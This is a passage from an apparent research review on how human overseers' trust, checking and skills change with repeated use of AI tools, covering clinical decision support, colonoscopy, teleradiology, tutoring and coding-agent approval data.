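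A perfect learner would also react less to a late error than to an early one. Under the uniform prior used earlier, someone who has seen one correct recommendation puts the chance that the next is wrong at 1/3. If it is wrong, the estimate rises to 2/4, or by 17 percentage points. After ten correct recommendations, an error raises the estimate only from 1/12 to 2/13, or by about 7 points. Tolerating a late error is reasonable if the error is isolated but dangerous if it is the first of many, as it was for the heart-sound tool. The overseer cannot tell which it is when the error occurs.

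The cases people see can also affect their trust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, rated their trust in advice on 21 short patient descriptions. Trust fell over one series of cases but stayed fairly steady over another. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones before they received any verdict, presumably because some of the wrong ones looked implausible. One could easily have concluded from the first series alone that trust generally declines over repeated decisions. The heart-sound trial had only one series, which is another reason to be cautious about its trends.

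Recovery after a poor start is less certain. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* draws on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues to predict that trust will decline even when an automated system steadily improves, because people first use it when it performs worst. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary overreliance or underreliance. One of its experiments used a delivery-planning task in which the AI's performance changed over four sessions. People tolerated errors better as they became more familiar with AI systems, though Kahr notes that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

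### Training with deliberate failures

If people learn from a tool's errors, an employer could deliberately introduce some during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who operated a simulated process-control plant using an automated diagnostic aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. More checking does not guarantee fewer errors, however, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a later review that training did not prevent automation bias.

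The conversation experiments suggest that such training works only if people are told which answers were wrong. The students who met four wrong answers in a row had in effect gone through failure training, and they became more cautious only if they learned that the answers were wrong. An employer can give this feedback because it knows which errors it planted. The training may also need to be repeated. In the legal experiments, reliance recovered within 14 cases of an early error, so a single planted failure at the start of a job may have little lasting effect.

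Training on planted failures, where the model is always wrong, may also lead people to distrust everything it recommends, which would be a mistake with a tool that is right on 90% of scans. The dot experiment suggests a better exercise, in which trainees see a mix of right and wrong advice with the tool's real confidence scores and learn which scores to doubt. Participants in that experiment did not return for a later test, so it is unclear how long the lesson would last.

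Another approach is to intervene when someone's trust is unusually high or low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people's reliance on an AI correlated strongly with their trust at the start of each interaction. Showing explanations or slowing the interaction down when trust was unusually high or low reduced inappropriate reliance. To do this, a workplace tool would have to estimate the user's current trust by asking repeatedly or inferring it from behaviour.

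### How short "repeated exposure" is

| Experiment | Decisions with the AI per person |
|---|---|
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | 5 conversations |
| Kahr and colleagues, on error timing | 14 legal cases |
| Kahr and colleagues, on accuracy and explanations | 20 legal cases |
| Clinical vignettes | 21 patient descriptions |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 40 heart sounds |
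| Li and Steyvers | 50 dot animations |
| Vinas and colleagues | 60 patients |

The dot experiment took a median of nine minutes, and the average conversation in the first conversation experiment lasted just over one minute. Clinicians A and B each read 100 scans, which would have taken them longer than the longest of these sessions. Kahr's delivery-planning experiment ran for longer, but its four sessions all fell within two weeks.

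Sessions this short can show quick learning and the immediate reaction to an error, but they are poorly suited to detecting a slow decline in checking. In the worked example of the cost-benefit account, an overseer with an easy-to-check explanation kept checking for 59 correct recommendations in a row. Half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial and the dot experiment were wrong, so no participant saw the long run of correct advice that should make checking seem pointless.

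De Jong raises the same problem for added reasoning steps, most of which researchers have tested only within single sessions. People may habituate to a repeated prompt, as they do to familiar computer warnings. They may also come to reflect only when the prompt appears, and so fail to develop the habit of questioning the AI themselves. In the heart-sound trial, the decide-first group had to make 40 unaided classifications, and their accuracy held up. None of these experiments could show whether clinicians would still listen as carefully after thousands of classifications.

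## Usage records from systems at work

Software in daily use can record thousands of decisions per person, far more than any of these experiments. For the CT tool, a log might show that a clinician opened a result at 2:14 a.m., accepted it eleven seconds later and moved on. It would not show whether the clinician looked at the images in those eleven seconds, and nobody may ever establish whether the tool was right about that patient. Most log entries therefore have at least two readings:

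| Log entry | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | Checked it and agreed | Did not look |
| Overrode the advice | Caught an error | Rejected good advice, or dismissed it to save time |
| Took less time than last month | Learned where to look | Stopped looking |
| Stopped opening the tool | Had no cases that needed it | Found it too much effort |

Biswas and Lin (2026) faced the first of these problems in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which used records of public chatbots. They used a language model to sort 368,644 replies to checkable answers. In 28.7% of the replies, people asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The rest counted as "accepting", which meant only that the person carried on without a visible check. That group would include people who looked the claim up elsewhere and found it correct, as well as people who never considered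 whether it was.

People who questioned one answer also tended to question the next, but this link became much weaker once Biswas and Lin accounted for some conversations containing more questioning throughout. The raw link therefore overstates any habit of questioning. Comparisons of new and long-standing users in any log need the same caution, because the two groups may be different kinds of people doing different work.

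### Repeated alerts

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and doctors override many of them. *Alert fatigue* is the usual name for responding less when alerts are frequent. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations for alert fatigue: overload and habituation.

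About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Their response to a newly introduced reminder did not fade over time, although habituation should have caused it to. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

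The problem seems to have come from repeated alerts on the same case that gave the clinician no new information. Overriding a repeated alert may be sensible, since the clinician has already considered it, and an override rate alone cannot distinguish this from carelessness. These alerts came from fixed rules, so it is unclear how far the result applies to AI advice that varies from case to case.

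### Modelling agreement across sessions

Researchers can at least measure whether people's agreement with an AI changes. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried out a method for this at two UK hospital trusts. At each site, four readers reviewed 180 stored chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's findings on each. This was a rehearsal, so no patient's care depended on it.

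The method estimates the probability *p* that a reader accepts the AI's output in session *s*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + u_r$$

Here β₀ sets the starting level of agreement, β₁ is the change per session, and *u* accounts for each reader *r* agreeing more or less often than average. At the first site, β₁ was close to zero and agreement stayed at about 72%. At the second site, β₁ was 0.074 (*p* = 0.020), so a typical reader's agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

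Luis and colleagues also kept a running total for each reader. With an expected agreement rate of 70%, each acceptance adds 0.3 to the total and each rejection subtracts 0.7, so the total drifts upwards if the reader agrees more than expected. At the second site, one reader's total drifted up, one drifted down and two showed no sustained trend. All four stayed within the limits set for chance variation. The formula uses the same β₁ for all four readers, so its *p*-value probably overstates the evidence that other readers would come to agree more.

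According to the abstract, the rise may reflect "evolving automation bias". But as the results section acknowledges, nobody can tell automation bias from well-founded trust without knowing the right answers. Suppose the AI is right on 80 X-rays out of 100, and a reader accepts 65 of the right outputs and 6 of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 71%. The rate would rise to 83% if the reader accepted either 12 more right outputs or 12 more wrong ones. To tell which had happened, a hospital would need an independent second reading of at least a sample of cases.

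The two sites also differed in ways that could explain the result. At the first, experienced radiographers did the reviews in dedicated sessions, while at the second, senior trainees fitted them around clinical duties and on-call work. Luis and colleagues could not analyse some of the second site's other monitoring data because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and they extracted it too late. A hospital that wants to study behavioural adaptation over a year has to arrange beforehand to store the data.

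### When people stop opening the tool

Staff may stop using an advisory AI system that they are free to ignore. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the system. According to Yesil, use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds that a physician would open the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

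If that reduction is the same every hour, a physician with an even chance of opening the software at the start of a shift has about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Yesil attributes this decline to exhaustion, which is plausible, but the hour of the shift is only an indirect measure of tiredness. Later hours might also be busier or bring more patients whose treatment is already settled.

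Use fell from the first week to the fourth. Novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned when the system was worth consulting. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which gives the second explanation some support. Fatigue within shifts does not readily explain the decline, since physicians start each shift afresh. Frequent errors were probably not the reason either, because reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But the system did not shorten patients' stays, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units, so physicians may have seen little benefit from the extra clicks.

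Physicians who abandon a system can't over-rely on it, but they also lose whatever help it gave. Abandonment also distorts the rest of the log. By the fourth week, the acceptance rate covers only the cases in which a physician still chose to consult the system, which may be the harder cases or the ones that came up early in a shift.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 users at a European university hospital adopted over five months. More than half of clinicians used it at least weekly. It mostly found information and helped with notes, so it saved work that clinicians had to do anyway. Whether this counts as "sustained use" depends on the measure. The 28 physicians in the one-month pilot had about 17 conversations each, whereas the later users averaged about 3 a month. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone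 lost interest, because pilot participants are usually keener than their colleagues and some of the later users may have joined late in the period.

Voluntary feedback also declined. Yuksel concludes that routine use makes people less likely to report problems, so a hospital should not take a lack of complaints as a sign that overseers are finding no errors.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

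If working with an AI changes how people look for problems, the change might show up when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) published records from four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not for others. Zhou (2025) gives a specialist's account of the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

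The main measure was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). Across 19 experienced doctors, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall has several possible explanations, the most obvious being that the doctors had lost some of their skill.

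A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the apparent loss of skill. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. That figure would have helped to settle the question.

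The patients might also have differed. Zhou is unsure whether chance alone decided which later patients had an examination without AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds time trends and seasonal variation as possible explanations. But the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the later detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. The drop in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

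The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. This pattern is weak evidence about the AI, because a centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to have a lower rate in the next three. But this kind of chance variation would not normally lower the average of all four centres.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou cites an earlier eye-tracking study that makes this believable, in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marker might still scan the screen less when the AI is off. Both explanations involve behavioural adaptation, but a reminder might correct a changed habit, while a lost skill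 would require retraining. The study did not include a later period without AI, which might have shown how quickly the rate recovered.

The importance of the missed growths is also uncertain. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about equally often in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

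| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenoma) | 28.4% | n/a | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp ≥ 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyp ≥ 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of a finding were 0.93 times their odds before its introduction, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. A decline that affected only smaller growths would not appear in this measure. The AI also made no significant difference to these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

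The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but their later rate of 36.3% does not show a lasting gain once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven, all with below-average starting rates, performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, so doctors with higher rates made up a larger share of the results. All seven were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

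The Polish fall is weak evidence of lost skill, but it is worth taking seriously as a warning. If the effect is real, it also distorts experiments that compare the same doctors with and without AI. Doctors who had come to depend on the AI would do worse without it, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

### Chess players who ask for feedback

Chess records have an advantage over medical records because software can score every move. Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert used this in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, a 2024 study of 52,000 players on an online platform where people can ask an AI to analyse their finished games.

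Players were far more likely to ask the AI for feedback after a success than after a failure, although their play improved after feedback on failures and worsened after feedback on successes. Stronger players asked more often, were more willing to ask about their failures and gained more from the feedback, so the AI widened the gap between strong and weak players.

These records are relevant to the idea that overseers will learn from feedback if an employer provides it. Participants in the dot experiment received a verdict every time, but people who can choose whether to look at feedback may look mostly at the cases that went well. Those who most need it may also be the least likely to look. The records can't be used to measure overreliance, because the AI here comments after the decision.

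### Coding agents and the approval of actions

A *coding agent* is an AI that writes software by running commands and editing files itself. A programmer approving a command judges whether it is safe and serves the task, whereas a clinician weighing advice judges whether an answer is right and often has their own to compare it with. The programmer usually has no first answer, so the experimenters' measures of switching do not apply. One task may need dozens of commands that make sense only together, and a harmful command takes effect once the programmer approves it.

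Many agents also let the user switch approval off. The user then moves from approving to monitoring, in Lauber-Rönsberg's terms, and can only interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for how people make this move with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, which by default asked for approval of each action when Anthropic collected the data. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

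One reading is that people become less careful. Auto-approved sessions, in which nobody reviews individual actions beforehand, become twice as common. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic prefers the reading that people change how they oversee the agent. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

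The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading less than it first seems to. According to the company's automated classification, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the person had received enough help. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions that resemble error correction rose from under 2% of turns to about 3%. New users can also refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so a fair comparison would count those refusals too.

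Anthropic's further explanations are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may also have been readier to use auto-approval from the start.

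Fewer interventions can also accompany better work. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards, because people can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

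Choosing between the readings would require knowing which actions were harmful and how many of them people stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as approval prompts accumulated. This finding supports the company's commercial decision to stop showing most of those prompts by default.

The same post contains approval rates from ordinary use. People approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading. It may be right, but if 97% of the actions were harmless, someone who read every request carefully would approve the same share. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that people do object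 to some of what the agent proposes. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and covers the whole task. But people may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.

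## Field studies, interviews and surveys over weeks and months

Logs record that someone clicked "accept", but rarely why. Researchers can find out whether overseers were bored, rushed or confident by spending months with them or questioning them afterwards, but usually can't learn how many errors the overseers caught.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of oversight as part of an everyday job. The researchers followed eight tutors through a three-month university statistics course in which 159 students discussed their exercises with an AI chat assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, pick out anything the assistant had done badly and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

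This monitoring happened after the student had already received the assistant's answer. The minimum was 40 conversations a week for the whole group. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course, so most went unread.

One researcher sat in on twelve weekly tutor meetings without taking part. The tutors discussed the task in one-hour workshops after 6 and 12 weeks. They also filled in four questionnaires, some of which included the SUS, about their needs and their work.

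Faas and colleagues sorted the answers by five qualities that organisational psychologists look for in good work: stimulation, mastery, autonomy, contact with other people, and tolerable demands. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had already applied these qualities to oversight, after workshops in which people checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

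The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but in the first workshop six of the eight called the task repetitive and seven were unsure whether their feedback made any difference. In the second, all eight raised both problems. One had earlier described the work as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors are there to help students.

The tutors were right to doubt that their feedback had much impact. The lecturer wanted to establish its quality before letting it affect students, so it changed the assistant only once, in week 9, when the researchers turned the recurring points into new instructions, mainly to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power.

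### What the new interface could and could not fix

That update was one of six changes made in week 9:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Seven tutors valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Showed a chat and a tutor's comment to all the tutors | Created a sense of community |
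| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Set a chat aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent the student a message | Allowed more targeted corrections, but students could not reply |
| Updated assistant | Put the tutors' feedback into effect | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

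Between the workshops, seven tutors' ratings of their own mastery rose and the eighth's stayed the same. Usability ratings also tended to improve, though tutors disagreed about how consistent and cumbersome the new interface was. Faas and colleagues report the SUS answers statement by statement instead of as a total out of 100, and treat all the questionnaire results as secondary because there were only eight tutors. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and all the changes were introduced together, so the improvement could come from the new features, the updated assistant or novelty.

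Most tutors still could not tell whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot give overseers a sense of impact when their interventions do not reliably reach the system or the people it affects.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. A screen can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to set it. Until that happens, nobody can calculate how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and the study did not try to.

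The filter was the most popular change, but tutors used it to find the chats that interested them most, and the assistant may make just as many mistakes in the dull ones. A course that relied on this kind of review would need to assign tutors some chats at random.

### Tolerable but dull

A task can be well within a person's capacity and still give them little reason to stay alert. The tutors' questionnaire measured tolerability by asking about constant pressure, conflicting expectations and interference with home life. A tutor could report none of these and still be bored from reading similar conversations repeatedly. The NASA-TLX has no scale for boredom either, so a dull job can get a reassuringly low score.

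Even the questions about stimulation may not measure boredom, because they covered whether the work required thinking, a variety of skills and solving problems without an obvious answer. Ratings for oversight and ordinary tutoring did not clearly differ, although tutors in both workshops complained that oversight was dull. Judging a borderline hint takes thought but can still be dull to do every week.

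Under-stimulation matters because oversight depends on noticing unusual cases. Attention drifts during live monitoring because little happens. The tutors had more to do, but much of it was repetitive, and one eventually did not want "to read it anymore". A person in that state may skim a conversation, expecting it to resemble the last one, and miss an error. Faas and colleagues expect both kinds of work to weaken self-control, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. They did not measure the tutors' attention, so the link to missed errors remains a prediction.

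Invisible impact gives people a further reason to check less. The earlier condition for a worthwhile check assumed that a reported error would be put right. If *p* is the overseer's estimate of the chance that a report changes anything, the condition becomes

$$q \times L \times d \times p > c$$

With *L* = 100, *d* = 0.6, *c* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, the break-even chance of an error rises from 5% to 25%. The beginner who would have stopped checking after the 19th correct recommendation now stops after the third. Making the task easier would lower *c*, but an employer might achieve more by telling overseers what happened to their reports.

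### A year in radiation oncology

Overseers with plenty of power over the outcome may also check less over time. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year with staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer at five sites of a North American hospital system. A commercial AI proposed radiation doses, which clinicians reviewed and adjusted. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud.

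At first, planning became 15% faster, the dose plans improved and staff reported more confidence. But after a few months, some became uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," one specialist said, and admitted, "I approve too quickly." Another remark described accepting a suggestion without knowing the reason for it. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust" and argue that ordinary performance figures do not show it until skills have declined.

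The interviews are good evidence that clinicians felt less sharp, but weaker evidence that they had lost skill. Measuring skill loss would require testing their unaided planning before and after the year. The colonoscopy records at least allowed a comparison of work without AI in both periods. Faster approval could also come from practice, if clinicians had learned which parts of a plan usually need adjusting. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in this field because, as Ehsan and colleagues point out, five different plans for one patient may all be valid. Many clinicians also thought from the start that AI might sideline them, which may have affected what they noticed and reported.

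When staff asked for help, the researchers added a display showing who had done what to a plan, when and why. Only clinicians could see these records, so that managers could not use them for surveillance. Ehsan and colleagues report that the display helped people resist overreliance and stay critically engaged. Like the tutors' peer sharing, it gave overseers access to their colleagues' judgement, which explanations of the AI's reasoning do not provide. Because the researchers added the display during the study, the study does not cover a full year with the original tool.

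### Logistics planners and a system that kept changing

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts could clearly describe its faults but had come to trust it anyway. Inconsistency disrupted their trust, as did frequent efforts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. The experts were recalling a long period, and planners who never came to trust the system may have moved to other jobs before the interviews.

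The experts also overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner might reject an efficient schedule because it gives one driver too many exhausting routes. Most reliance measures would record this as under-reliance, even though the planner is weighing something the system leaves out, much as participants in the hiring experiment could use a personality score that the AI never received. An employer who sees many overrides should ask about the reasons before trying to reduce them.

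The tutors' main request was for the assistant to keep changing in response to their feedback, but frequent changes made the planning system harder for the planners to follow. Occasional updates, each with a note on the feedback that prompted it, might satisfy both groups, although neither study tested this.

### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Stability matters because people adapt their checking to the faults they know. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI daily for chest X-rays for four years, and 10 experts who develop AI for medical imaging.

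Several radiologists said they read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then return to the image to compare the two. No software forces them to decide first. With use, they had also learned the tool's typical errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads or bone for disease. They recheck findings where it often fails and move faster where it is reliable.

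This is the most encouraging account of behavioural adaptation in these interviews and surveys, because the radiologists seem to have learned from experience where to direct their effort. But it rests on interviews of 20 to 30 minutes, and they may have described how they mean to work rather than what they do at the end of a long list. The study recruited only radiologists who had used such tools for at least three years, so it left out anyone who had given up on them early. Participants also averaged 16 years in radiology, and some of their skill at spotting false alarms must come from that experience rather than from practice with the AI.

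Radiologists probably also learn more about a tool's false alarms than about its misses. A false alarm appears on the screen, where an expert can recognise it, but a missed abnormality comes to light only if the radiologist finds it unaided or the patient returns. One participant said that if the AI marks the area she is already concerned about, "then we're done". As in the student-dropout experiment, agreement with the AI may reassure users too much.

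The interviews also suggest that people will put up with little extra work. One developer said that even one extra click is unacceptable, because someone who does a task 100 times makes 100 extra clicks. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day. De Jong adds that workplaces that measure speed will struggle to justify a reasoning step that slows people down, especially if a competing tool lacks one.

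### Too many false alarms

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed users of a tool much like the CT tool in the running example. The 65 respondents worked for a national practice whose radiologists read scans remotely.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 12 |
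| Reviewing false alarms costs more time than the tool is worth | 22 |
| The tool has reduced my reading time | 7 |
| The tool makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 33 |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 |
| I look less thoroughly when the tool finds nothing | 4 |

A fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if bleeds are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool is right on 90% of the scans with a bleed and 90% of those without. It flags 45 real bleeds and 95 scans with no bleed, so about two alerts in three are false. The 860 scans it doesn't flag include 5 missed bleeds, an error rate of 0.6%.

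The more dangerous errors are therefore in the group that seems least worth checking. With the break-even point of 5% from the earlier example, the cost-benefit account predicts that people will check the alerts but not the negative results. Only four radiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly after a negative result. The true number could be higher, because admitting this is embarrassing and people may not notice that they have relaxed. It could also be as low as reported, since radiologists must read every scan anyway and few of these radiologists trusted the tool to overrule them.

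The survey took place once and had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether practice made the false alarms easier to handle. Radiologists had to remember or imagine reading without the tool to say whether it saved time, and they may recall annoying interruptions more easily than uneventful scans. Dissatisfied radiologists may also have been more likely to respond. Brain imaging specialists were more likely than the others to say that false alarms outweighed the benefits (12 of 23, compared with 10 of 42), perhaps because they needed less help.

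### Lower load with information collected in advance

In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) found lower reported load with an AI tool. They surveyed 131 practitioners who carry out first assessments in nine NHS talking-therapy services. Some patients had referred themselves through a chatbot, which gave the practitioner a summary of symptoms and risks and suggested the most likely problems. Others came through a family doctor, by telephone or by another route that usually produced less information.

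Practitioners thought back over the previous 30 days and rated assessments done with and without the AI's information. On a shortened NASA-TLX, scored from 0 to 6, average load was 3.5 with the information and 3.9 without it. Mental demand, time pressure and negative feelings were lower with it, but practitioners did not report working significantly less hard. They also felt better about the AI-supported assessments (4.7 against 3.8 on a scale of well-being).

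A lower load is plausible because the tool takes over work that the practitioner would otherwise do during the appointment. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two routes, and those who chose the chatbot may have been younger or had simpler problems. The ratings also relied on memory, as each practitioner summed up a month of appointments in two sets of ratings, always starting with the AI-supported ones. The difference in load was larger among practitioners who saw more of the AI's reports. This could reflect practice, but practitioners were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show whether anyone's load fell over time. At least one author is affiliated with Limbic, the company that makes the tool.

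The survey had no question about whether practitioners had noticed wrong suggestions. A summary that makes an assessment less demanding could also fix the practitioner's attention on the AI's diagnosis before the patient has spoken.

### Faster decisions after six months

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline-based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, tracked changes over time by questioning the same 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors more than once. These doctors worked at general and rural hospitals and used an AI that recommended diagnoses and treatment based on official guidelines. Most of the study concerned tumour boards, panels of specialists who agree on treatment for cancer patients, but these 37 doctors used the AI without one.

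| | Decided on treatment within 30 minutes | Agreed that the AI saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0 of 37 | n/a |
| First use | 6 of 37 | n/a |
| After 3 months | 14 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| After 6 months | 23 of 34 | 20 of 34 |

The share of doctors who rated the AI's convenience as good or very good also rose, from 54% at three months to 94% at six. Drop-out cannot explain the faster decisions. Even if all three missing doctors had needed more than 30 minutes, the share who decided within 30 minutes at six months would be 62%, still above the 40% at three months.

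Practice is the most likely explanation, and the one Ivashchuk and Hovornyan favour. But the doctors may have become more familiar with the cancer guidelines as well as the software, and the study had no group without AI to separate the two effects. Greater familiarity with the guidelines might explain why the doctors became faster but no more likely to agree that the AI saves time. The doctors estimated their own times in broad bands, and the study included only newly diagnosed patients aged 20 to 60 without other serious illnesses.

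Doctors might also have become faster by checking less. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) hints at how this could happen. In three surveys over six months at a German campus, daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less confident that they could prove the answers to hard problems correct. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined, so the change may partly reflect who answered. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan collected only questionnaires from the general and rural doctors, so their study doesn't show whether the quicker treatment plans were as good as the slower ones.
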